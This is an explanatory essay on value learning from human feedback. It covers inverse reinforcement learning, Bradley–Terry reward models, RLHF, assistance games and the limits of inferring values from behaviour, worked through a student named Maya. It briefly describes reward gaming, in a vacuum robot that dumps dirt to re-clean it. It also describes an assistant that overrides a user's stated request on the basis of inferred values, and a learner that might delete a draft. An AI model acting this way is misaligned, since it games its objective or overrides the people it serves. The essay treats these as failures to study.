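# Value learning from human feedback and what it assumes about the person being modelled

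## What does a value learner do with what a person says and does?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine work out what a person values from what that person chooses, rates, demonstrates and says, so that the machine can act on it. The field arose because people are bad at writing down objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. Value learning replaces the hand-written objective with an inferred one. The learner, meaning the system together with its designers' modelling choices, observes or questions people and estimates a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or reply a number.

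One philosophical objection is that people hold views about what matters, put them in their own words and can usually give reasons for them, while a reward function contains only numbers. Whether anything important is lost depends on what the calculation takes in and leaves out.

### From behaviour to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the task is to take measurements of an actor's behaviour over time and "determine the reward function being optimized". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote this definition from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave it in 2000. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea back to 1964 work on optimal control.

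Inferring a person's values from what they say and do requires a human model, an assumption about how those values produce their choices. The first version assumed an expert who always acts optimally for their own reward function. Each observed act then rules out every reward function under which another act would have been better. People make mistakes, so researchers in 2007 and 2008 replaced the perfect expert with a noisy one, who picks better options more often than worse ones.

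How much the model of the person matters depends on the learner's purpose. A learner that only imitates a person can copy their mistakes along with everything else. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on AI alignment, describes the larger aim of learning a function that captures "what humans care about", which a more capable system could then pursue better than people do. To improve on what people do, the learner has to identify which of their actions were mistakes.

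Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the noisy chooser its general form, the Boltzmann or "noisily rational" choice rule:

P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

Here C is the set of options open to the person and c is the one they take. The function ψ maps an option to behaviour of the machine, because the reward function, r, can score what the machine does but cannot directly score a sentence or a push. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann rule as the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions if all one knows about a person is that their choices come, on average,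 within some fixed margin of the best.

With two options, β set to 1 and no translation needed, the rule shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding ten to both changes nothing.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

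Most people have met value learning through chat assistants, whose developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps:

1. Human annotators rank alternative replies from a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several annotators judged the same replies, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority vote.
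3. From these rankings the developers train a reward model, a network that can score any reply, including replies no annotator ever saw.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and typically took three to five seconds to say which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers treated reward as a hidden factor that explains the contractors' judgements and fitted it with the Bradley–Terry formula. An answer of "equally good" counted half for each clip. When a contractor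 said that two clips could not be compared, the researchers left the comparison out of the data.

Current practice still uses the formula, but alongside other methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised online in September 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In his account, RLHF mostly governs style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Language models now write most of the example answers and produce some of the preference data. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and outsiders do not know what share of the preference data comes from people.

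### Maya and her essays

Suppose a student named Maya tells her writing assistant, "I want frank criticism." Over some months, it shows her 100 pairs of comments on her essays, each pair with one gentle and one frank comment, and she picks the gentle one 73 times. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner distinguishes comments only as gentle or frank and learns from Maya alone.

The learner finds the reward gap d that makes a 73 per cent share most likely. Setting 0.73 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) gives d = ln(0.73 / 0.27), or 0.99, so the gentler comment's reward is higher by about 1.

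A reward model reaches the same result by trial and error. For each comparison, the training penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the comment Maya picked. The average penalty over her choices is 0.69 with a gap of 0, 0.58 with a gap of 1, and 0.67 with a gap of 2, so training settles on a gap near 1.

That number depends on the human model as well as on Maya. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a tenth of all answers were random, and making the same assumption here raises the gap to 1.13. Doubling β halves the gap.

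This calculation doesn't use Maya's statement "I want frank criticism". Its inputs are 73, 27 and a rule about how people choose, so the result would be the same if she had said "please be kind" or nothing at all. In real chat assistants, the reward model scores a reply together with the preceding conversation, so it does receive her sentence if she types it there. But training fits the scores to raters' choices, so a request for frankness raises the score of frank replies only to the extent that raters who saw such requests chose frank replies.

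The fourth step can then exaggerate the result. Lambert gives the usual objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the original model is gentle half the time and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy is gentle in 73 per cent of replies, the same share as in Maya's choices. With a weight of 0.1, it is gentle more than 99.9 per cent of the time, even though Maya chose the other reply in more than a quarter of cases.

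### What the calculation assumes about her

The first assumption is that Maya's values don't change. The formula adds up 100 choices as if one fixed reward function had produced them all. If Maya had picked the gentle comment in all of the first 50 pairs but only 23 of the last 50, because she was growing used to criticism, the total would still be 73 and the gap about 1. Lambert observes that people's preferences drift constantly and can shift while they label a long run of examples.

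The calculation also combines what Maya gets from kindness and what she gets from candour into a single number, which requires trading one against the other at some rate. Lambert acknowledges that preference modelling in general, at best, compresses a reward with many dimensions into one dimension.

Third, her choices must follow her values except for noise. Once the gentle comment has the higher reward, the learner treats the 27 frank picks as errors, even though they are the ones that agree with what she said. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating β (assuming too little noise) is especially harmful to the inference, and that estimating β from the person's behaviour helps and can roughly absorb many systematic biases. Even so, the other 73 picks would also fit a Maya who values frankness but avoids it when tired.

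Finally, the learner supplies the features, the properties to which it can attach value. Jeon and colleagues illustrate their rule with a robot crossing a room, whose possible rewards consist of weights on avoiding the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal. If somebody keeps off the rug because it was her grandmother's, the robot can record only a weight on rug avoidance. Large reward models form their features from text and comparisons instead of a hand-written list. This frees them from the designer's few choices but does not give them Maya's own concepts.

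Even a good fit on all four counts would not guarantee good behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers fit the reward to predict comparisons and then use it to train behaviour, tacitly assuming that the best behaviour under the fitted reward is also the best under the true one.

### Putting her sentence into the calculation

A designer can use what Maya says. Jeon and colleagues show how to do this by treating nearly everything a person does as a choice among options, most of which nobody listed.

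| What the person does | Options the learner assumes | What the learner concludes, allowing for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | The two clips | The picked clip has the higher reward |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | This way has the highest reward |
| Gives an instruction in words | Every instruction she might have given | Behaviour that fits this one has a higher average reward than behaviour that fits the others |
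| Writes down a reward function | Every reward function she might have written | This one leads to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind |
| Switches the machine off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping has a higher reward than carrying on |

The approach can make a machine better at interpreting what people say. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a robot that considers what else the speaker could have said will infer that someone who wanted it to stand still would have asked for that, and will keep moving along the shore.

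The rule treats Maya's sentence as one more choice. Suppose she could have said either "I want frank criticism" or "I want gentle criticism", with β again at 1. Her sentence counts as much as picking one frank comment, so the tally becomes 73 to 28 and the reward gap falls from 0.99 to 0.96. The designer may decide that speech is more reliable than clicking and give it a higher β. With β at 10 for speech, the gap drops to 0.53, and the gentle comment still has the higher reward. The designer's choice of β therefore determines how much weight the learner gives to what Maya says.

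In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggests that a learner should begin with what people say about how they want their lives to go. The reply is that this is itself a theory of human error, which assumes that anything people do may be mistaken except what they say on that subject. That theory could be false. For example, people might say they want to be free from manipulation when they would have been better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

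A chat assistant with user memory can instead store Maya's sentence as text and add it to the language model's input before each reply. The sentence then works as an instruction and doesn't have to be part of a reward function, although training on other people's choices has already shaped how the model responds to such instructions.

### Machines that are uncertain of the reward

In the methods described so far, the person provides evidence and the machine learns from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a two-sided arrangement called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at each step. The reward depends on a fixed parameter, θ, that the human knows and the robot does not. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and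 updates it as it observes the human's actions. It never acquires goals of its own, so if it learns that the human wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for them and not for itself.

In their example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human very slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this behaviour and started with no idea of θ would conclude that paperclips are worth much more than staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have good reason to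 act differently from how they would act alone.

This framework is an improvement for Maya in one respect, because it lets her teach and lets the machine ask questions. But it still assumes that θ never changes and that Maya knows it from the start. Whether uncertainty about θ also makes a machine accept correction is a separate question.

### Whose values the model describes

The people who supply the data are often not the people the assistant serves, though Maya has been both so far. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, following detailed written instructions. Applications also collect judgements from users by showing two replies side by side or offering a thumbs-up button. Developers may use these judgements for training or only to compare models, so Maya's 100 picks might not influence the assistant that answers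 her.

An annotator's choices need not express the annotator's values either. Coyne quotes the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later chat assistants: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They screened applicants for the annotation work partly by how often the applicants agreed with the researchers' own judgements, with a soft threshold of 75 per cent. In Constitutional AI, a language model does the ranking using a list of written principles, so no individual's choices enter at that step.

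The reward gap means something different when it is fitted to judgments pooled from many people. Suppose 100 annotators each judge one pair, and 73 of them would always prefer gentle comments while the other 27 would always prefer frank ones. Bradley–Terry gives the same gap of about 1 as it did for Maya, because it has no term for disagreement between people and can't distinguish a division of opinion from one person's wavering. The reward then describes the population's average, and a user who belongs to the 27 gets a service fitted to other people's preferences.

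### Three separate charges

Critics who say that a learner replaces Maya's view with its own may mean any of three things, each of which can occur without the others. The first is redescription, where the learner restates her view in its own terms. The second is treating her judgement as data, where the learner uses what she says only as evidence for predicting something about her. The third is override, where the learner acts against her stated judgement on the basis of a value it has inferred.

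A value learner can also redescribe what a person asks for. A designer treats Maya's request for frank comments on her essay as settling how the assistant should behave, and the learner scores each comment by the number of faults it names. By "frank", Maya means the candour of a reader who wants the essay to succeed, which the fault count leaves out. She still gets what she asked for as long as the comments that name the most faults are also the candid ones. Neither the designer nor the learner has used her request to predict anything or acted against it.

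In a pure case of judgement as data, the learner uses the word "frank" as Maya means it, because she marks which comments are frank herself. It then treats her statement that she wants frank comments as one observation among many. Suppose that this time she picks the frank comment 73 times in 100. Her choices agree with her statement, so the assistant is frank, which suits her. But the learner counted her statement only as evidence, and enough contrary choices would have outweighed it.

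An assistant can override Maya's request even when it leaves her view intact and gives the request real standing. Suppose the designers build an assistant that uses her own notion of frankness and follows her request because she made it, whatever her clicks predict. They add one exception. The assistant has inferred from her choices that she also values encouragement, a word she uses herself, and on the night before a deadline it acts on that inference. It sends the gentle comment, with a note saying that it has departed from her request.

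Several of these charges apply to the original calculation, which gave a gap of about 1. Sorting comments into gentle and frank may already redescribe what Maya cares about. The calculation also left her sentence out of the sum, so it did not treat what she said as data. If the assistant now follows the number and sends her gentle comments, it overrides her, and its reward function does not register the override.

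## Can behaviour alone show what a person values?

Maya's 73 gentle picks gave a reward gap of about 1 because the learner assumed that her choices follow her values except for random noise. But people also make systematic errors. They put off unpleasant tasks, underestimate how long work will take and overestimate their control over chance events. A learner that allows for such errors has to infer both what a person values and how they turn those values into choices, from their choices alone.

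Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot determine both what a person values and how the person turns those values into choices from the choices alone, however many it observes.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, (p, R). R is a reward function, and p, the planner, is a rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair is compatible with the person's actual policy, π, if p(R) = π.

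Suppose we make the learner's task as easy as possible by giving it the person's whole policy and an exact model of the environment, so it can already predict everything the person will do. Even then, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

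Three compatible pairs show how far the explanations can differ:

- A rational planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. This person wants to do exactly what they do.
- An anti-rational planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the one above. This person wants to avoid everything they do and fails every time.
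- A fixed habit ignores rewards altogether, and the reward is zero everywhere. This person wants nothing.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward leaves the person's order of preference unchanged. Others disappear once the learner has watched a rational person in enough different environments, but more environments might not help if the person could be irrational in unknown ways.

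### Two explanations of Maya's choices

Suppose that "gentle" and "frank" are Maya's own categories, so that no mismatch of concepts gets in the way. Let d be the amount by which she values a gentle comment above a frank one. Let b be a pull towards comfort, which affects her clicks but is no part of what she values. With β at 1, her chance of picking the gentle comment is:

P(gentle) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

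| Explanation | Value of gentle over frank (d) | Pull towards comfort (b) | Predicted gentle picks | Better reply for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | +1 | 0 | 73% | Gentle |
| Temptation | −1 | +2 | 73% | Frank |
| Habit | 0 | +1 | 73% | No difference |

Only the sum of d and b affects the prediction. After 100 picks, the 95 per cent margin of error on that sum is about ±0.44, and after 10,000 it would be about ±0.04. But how much of the sum is value and how much is pull remains exactly as uncertain as before she made any picks.

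Observing Maya under different conditions gives the learner more data but doesn't settle what she values. Suppose she picks the gentle comment 73 per cent of the time at night and 27 per cent of the time in the morning. She may value frankness at both times but fail to act on it when she is tired, or she may value gentleness at night and frankness in the morning, and act on her values both times. Most people would trust the choices she makes when rested, but that judgement about which choices count can't be learned from the choices themselves.

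Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the learner does, some reward function it cannot rule out makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Maya's case shows why the bound is half. An assistant that always sends gentle comments loses nothing if the taste explanation is true and 1 per comment if the temptation explanation is true. Always sending frank comments reverses those losses. Choosing by coin toss loses 0.5 per comment on average under either explanation, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

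### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Simplicity is a poor reason to prefer the taste explanation and send Maya gentle comments. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest, so a learner might reject the temptation explanation because it has one more part. But people do feel such temptations, and favouring the simplest explanation also fails as a general method.

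Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They argue that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because running the planner on its reward function yields the policy, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy. Each of the three odd pairs above needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The intended pair can also be changed by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back. The new pair describes a person with the same behaviour and opposite values, and its program is only a few symbols longer.

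These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. One could avoid them with a language contrived so that a single symbol stands for the intended pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the odd ones, partly because a realistic planner must contain so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that matches our judgements about bias has to get the size of such effects right.

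One could object that the policy already contains those effects, because it predicts what people will pay. Perhaps the shortest description of Maya's behaviour includes her real values and weaknesses, in which case the intended pair would be about as simple as any other. But this objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair. Its program differs from the intended one by a few symbols, and could even be shorter in a language with a short command for "minimise" and a long one for "maximise". A learner can rule it out only by assuming that people do roughly what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this sort of premise a normative assumption, and present their result as a case of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

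### Assuming that people choose rationally

In practice, researchers start by choosing a model of how people make decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that do this, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and that their choices look random only because an observer cannot see everything that influences them. These assumptions let researchers address questions that a record of behaviour alone cannot answer. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so past data are of little help in predicting the effect of a lower rate. Economists inferred Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax would leave most citizens better off. That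 conclusion depends on the assumption that people chose their cars rationally.

The method can work well when people know what they are doing. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers mostly know their own journeys, so assuming that they choose sensibly probably introduces little error. The method is harder to apply to Maya's feelings about criticism of her essays.

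Even with a correct model of how people choose, their behaviour doesn't fully reveal what they value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, for noisily rational people who plan ahead, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". A commuter who enjoys arriving at a station, and dislikes leaving it by the same amount after discounting for time, will take the same trains as one who is indifferent to both. Choosing between these two reward functions requires a further convention, and economists and computer scientists use different ones.

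*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that leaving a factor out of the model can distort the preferences it infers. For example, if a cyclist avoids a bridge because she believes it is closed, a learner that doesn't model her beliefs will infer that she dislikes the bridge. The review also points out that two methods can produce the same policy even though the reward and the noise mean different things in each.

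The calculation gives no sign that anything has gone wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when people do not choose in the way the model assumes, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be their own. Maya's gap of 0.99, for example, is the right answer for someone who feels no pull towards comfort, but Maya may feel one.

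One response is to keep every explanation that fits the behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to AI systems, since an observer can only partly infer a system's internal model of the world from what it does. Instead of a single prediction, the paper derives bounds on how such a system might act in new conditions. A learner that did the same for Maya would report that d could be +1 or −1, which would be a good reason to ask her. It would still need some assumption about what her answer shows.

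### How much does a wrong human model matter?

No human model will ever be perfect, so a designer needs to know how much a small error in the model can affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model can lead to either a slightly wrong reward or a disastrous one.

They compare the assumed model with real behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Their negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any finite set of observations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward differs from the inferred reward by at least half the width of the range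 of possible rewards.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines which end of the scale has the higher reward. The person is noisily rational, except that when the low end has the higher reward, they wildly overvalue a tiny interval around one number. Suppose the learner observes a single pick, the number 1, which lies in that interval. It infers that the high end has the higher reward, when in fact the low end does. The interval is so small that the person hardly differs overall from the learner's model of them. Hong and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely in practice, because the example places the bias on exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe.

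Their positive result needs two conditions. The reward must be identifiable, meaning that a learner with the correct human model would find exactly one best-fitting reward. And both the real behaviour and the assumed model must be strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must never make that action attractive again. Under these conditions:

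average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the human model

The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward. The bound is linear, so halving the divergence halves the largest average squared error the bound allows. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is limited when short-sightedness and misunderstanding of how the environment works are limited. But the log-concavity condition can fail in simple settings, such as their three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

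Researchers tested how errors in the model of a person affect the reward inferred from that person's behaviour. They used small navigation tasks and Lunar Lander, a game about steering a craft onto a landing pad. The simulated players underestimated the chance of slipping, cared too little about the future, misjudged the craft's acceleration or were still learning the game. The researchers also recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a single model on their combined play. They then shifted the learner's assumptions in steps from a near-perfect player towards this trained model. The error in the inferred reward fell as the learner's model of the player improved, and a small error in that model never led to a very large error in the reward in these experiments. The conditions were favourable because the reward was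 a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the researchers knew its true value.

The identifiability condition sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Suppose the temptation explanation is true of Maya, but the learner's model includes no pull. Given her true values, the model predicts gentle picks 27 per cent of the time, but she makes them 73 per cent of the time. The model is badly wrong, so the bound allows a large error. The learner cannot measure that divergence without her true values, and its model fits her picks perfectly at the values it has inferred.

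### Learning the biases from data

If assuming the wrong bias is dangerous, the learner might instead infer the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that mistakes this poor forecast for a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

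Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner and trained it on the choices of simulated people moving around a grid in which a few squares had positive or negative rewards. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them.

For the method to work, Shah and colleagues had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This did not rule out the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To apply the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the biased choices. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred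 rewards.

| Method | What the learner assumes | Share of available reward, averaged over 12 simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed human model | The person never errs | 67% |
| Fixed human model | The person errs only at random | 80% |
| Learned planner | Same planning across tasks; wants known in some tasks | 90% |
| Learned planner | Same planning across tasks; person close to optimal | 86% |
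| Learned planner | Same planning across tasks only | 3% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming a wrong one. The version in the bottom row, which made neither of the further assumptions, recovered almost none of the reward but predicted behaviour best. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, it predicted 72 per cent of their moves after the researchers had rearranged the walls, compared with 62 per cent for the version that knew some of the person's wants. A learner can therefore get better at predicting people while learning almost nothing about what they value.

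The neural network also planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For a simulated person who made no errors, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the available reward, while the version with some known wants recovered 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning biases, at least with the networks of 2019. They did not test the method on real people.

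A more modest approach keeps the Boltzmann rule and estimates only β, the rationality level, for each type of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gave people a known reward to pursue, measured how reliably they pursued it and used the result to interpret their later feedback. In a study with seven users, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped a great deal when the machine could choose which type of feedback to request, because demonstrations are more informative when people are highly rational and comparisons are more informative when they are not. But in simulations of over-optimistic people, who expect good outcomes more often than they occur, estimating β brought no improvement.

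Estimating β cannot show whether Maya's choices reflect taste or temptation, because a different β changes the size of the gap but never its sign. For calibration, a designer could ask her to pick whichever comment names more faults and count her mistakes. But that would measure how carefully she clicks when following an instruction, and the pull towards comfort might be absent because she would not be choosing what to hear about her own work. The researchers acknowledge that they assume a calibration reward can be put into a person's head, and that this may be difficult in some settings.

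*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes to skip the human model and train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards are known or where someone can label them. The labels then supply the missing assumption. If the person labelling sessions like Maya's believes that students who click on gentle comments want gentleness, the system will learn to infer that preference from those clicks.

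### Looking inside the person, or asking them

How a person reaches a decision could also be evidence of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two motives imply exactly opposite rewards in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read its code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to be sure that a variable named "cards" represented the cards, and doing the same for a human brain would require a theory of what its states mean.

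It is much easier to ask. Maya has already said that she wants frank criticism, which seems to favour the temptation explanation over the taste explanation. How strongly it does so depends on how the learner assumes students' requests relate to their values. Suppose the learner initially considers the two explanations equally likely. If it assumes that students ask for the kind of criticism they value nine times in ten, her statement raises the probability of the temptation explanation to 90 per cent. If it keeps that assumption for students who value frankness, but assumes that eight in ten of those who value gentleness also ask for frankness because they want to seem serious, the probability rises only to 53 per cent.

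Asking Maya more questions leads to the same difficulty. She could say that she regrets her gentle picks, or that she meant what she said, and either answer would be informative if she is sincere and knows her own mind. But a policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense covers everything a person does, including what they say, so their theorem applies to her answers as well as her clicks.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give evidence that people's assessments of themselves are unstable. The order of questions in a survey can change the values people report. In experiments on choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People also tend to miss their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner cannot simply adopt a person's own view of how rational they are, since that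 view depends on their history and on how the question is worded. This evidence shows that a learner needs some rule for deciding which of a person's statements to rely on, but not that statements are a worse guide than clicks, which also vary with mood and presentation.

People still judge one another's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A friend who hears Maya ask for frankness and then sees her wince at it will probably think she finds criticism hard and wants it anyway. Language models train on a great deal of writing in which people make such judgements, so a learner built on one may well reach the same conclusion. It would then be relying on other people's assumptions about Maya, which her behaviour cannot confirm.

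Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some assumption about how a person's values lead to their behaviour has to come from outside the behaviour. The proof does not require that assumption to contradict the person. A designer could adopt the rule that when Maya's clicks and her considered statements disagree, the statements show what she values and the clicks show what she finds hard to resist. Under that rule, the 73 gentle picks support the temptation explanation, and the assistant sends frank comments. Her clicks are not evidence for or against the rule.

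## Can the learner find out how the person sees the situation?

Alice wants a cup of coffee and strongly prefers a nearby bakery to the fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know that she can cut through, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. A standard learner whose model of the area includes this route concludes that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

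*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to describe an error that involves neither temptation nor random slips. Alice made the best choice open to her in the city as she pictured it, but the learner wrongly assumed that her picture matched its own. Rane and colleagues call such a picture a construal, the simplified version of a situation that a person uses to plan and choose. People simplify because their attention is limited and a simpler picture takes less effort to plan with. But a construal can badly mislead an observer, as in the earlier case of the cyclist who avoided a bridge because she believed it was closed.

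The same mistake could do harm in practice. Some people don't apply for financial support because they don't know they qualify. A learner that assumed they knew would record them as uninterested.

### Inferring the construal along with the reward

The standard learner uses Bayes' rule to judge how probable each reward function is, given the route it has observed:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

Here ζ is the route, R is a candidate reward function and P(R) is how probable the learner thought R was before seeing the route. P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with that reward function would take that route. To calculate it, the learner assumes the person plans with the true transition function, T, which gives the actual consequences of each action, including trying the door.

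Rane and colleagues add the person's construal as a second unknown:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

T̃ is the version of the transition function that the person plans with. The learner now scores pairs, each combining something the person might want with a way they might picture the world.

Suppose there are four possible Alices, all equally likely at the start, and each goes to her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach.

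| Alice prefers | Knows about the open building | Predicted destination | Probability after one trip to the fast-food restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery | 0 |
| Bakery | No | Fast food | 1/3 |
| Fast food | Yes | Fast food | 1/3 |
| Fast food | No | Fast food | 1/3 |

The standard learner considers only the two versions of Alice who know about the building, so after one trip it assigns a probability of 100 per cent to her preferring fast food. The joint learner still assigns a probability of one in three to her preferring the bakery. If it had assumed beforehand that only one person in ten knows about the building, that probability would be 47 per cent.

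More observations can then show which explanation is right. Suppose the bakery runs a stall on the open street for a day, and Alice buys her coffee there. Both trips make sense only if Alice prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the building. The standard learner can't explain both trips with any single preference, so it has to treat one as noise.

### How large can the error be?

Rane and colleagues give an upper bound on the cost of ignoring construals. It compares how well two policies would do in the real world, one learned with the person's construal taken into account and one learned without it:

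gap in total reward ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, available in a single step. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much later rewards count. The mismatch is calculated for the situation and action on which the true transition function and the person's version disagree most. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome, and it ranges from 0, when the two functions are identical, to 2.

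The bound grows quickly as future rewards count for more. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The bound also depends on the single worst disagreement, however accurate the rest of the person's picture is. Alice is sure that she can't get through the building when in fact she always could, so her mismatch is 2. With γ at 0.9, this one error raises the bound to 180 times R_max. But total reward can only range from −10 to +10 times R_max, so no two policies can differ by more than 20 times R_max, and the bound guarantees nothing.

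### Testing the idea in mazes

A bound shows only how bad the error could be, so Rane and colleagues also tested the two learners in small mazes. Each maze contained three-by-three blocks of squares that looked like solid obstacles, but some blocks had a slightly lighter square, called a notch, that a walker could pass through. They simulated four walkers. Each walker either used the notches or treated every block as a wall, and preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one. The learners saw each walker's route through three mazes.

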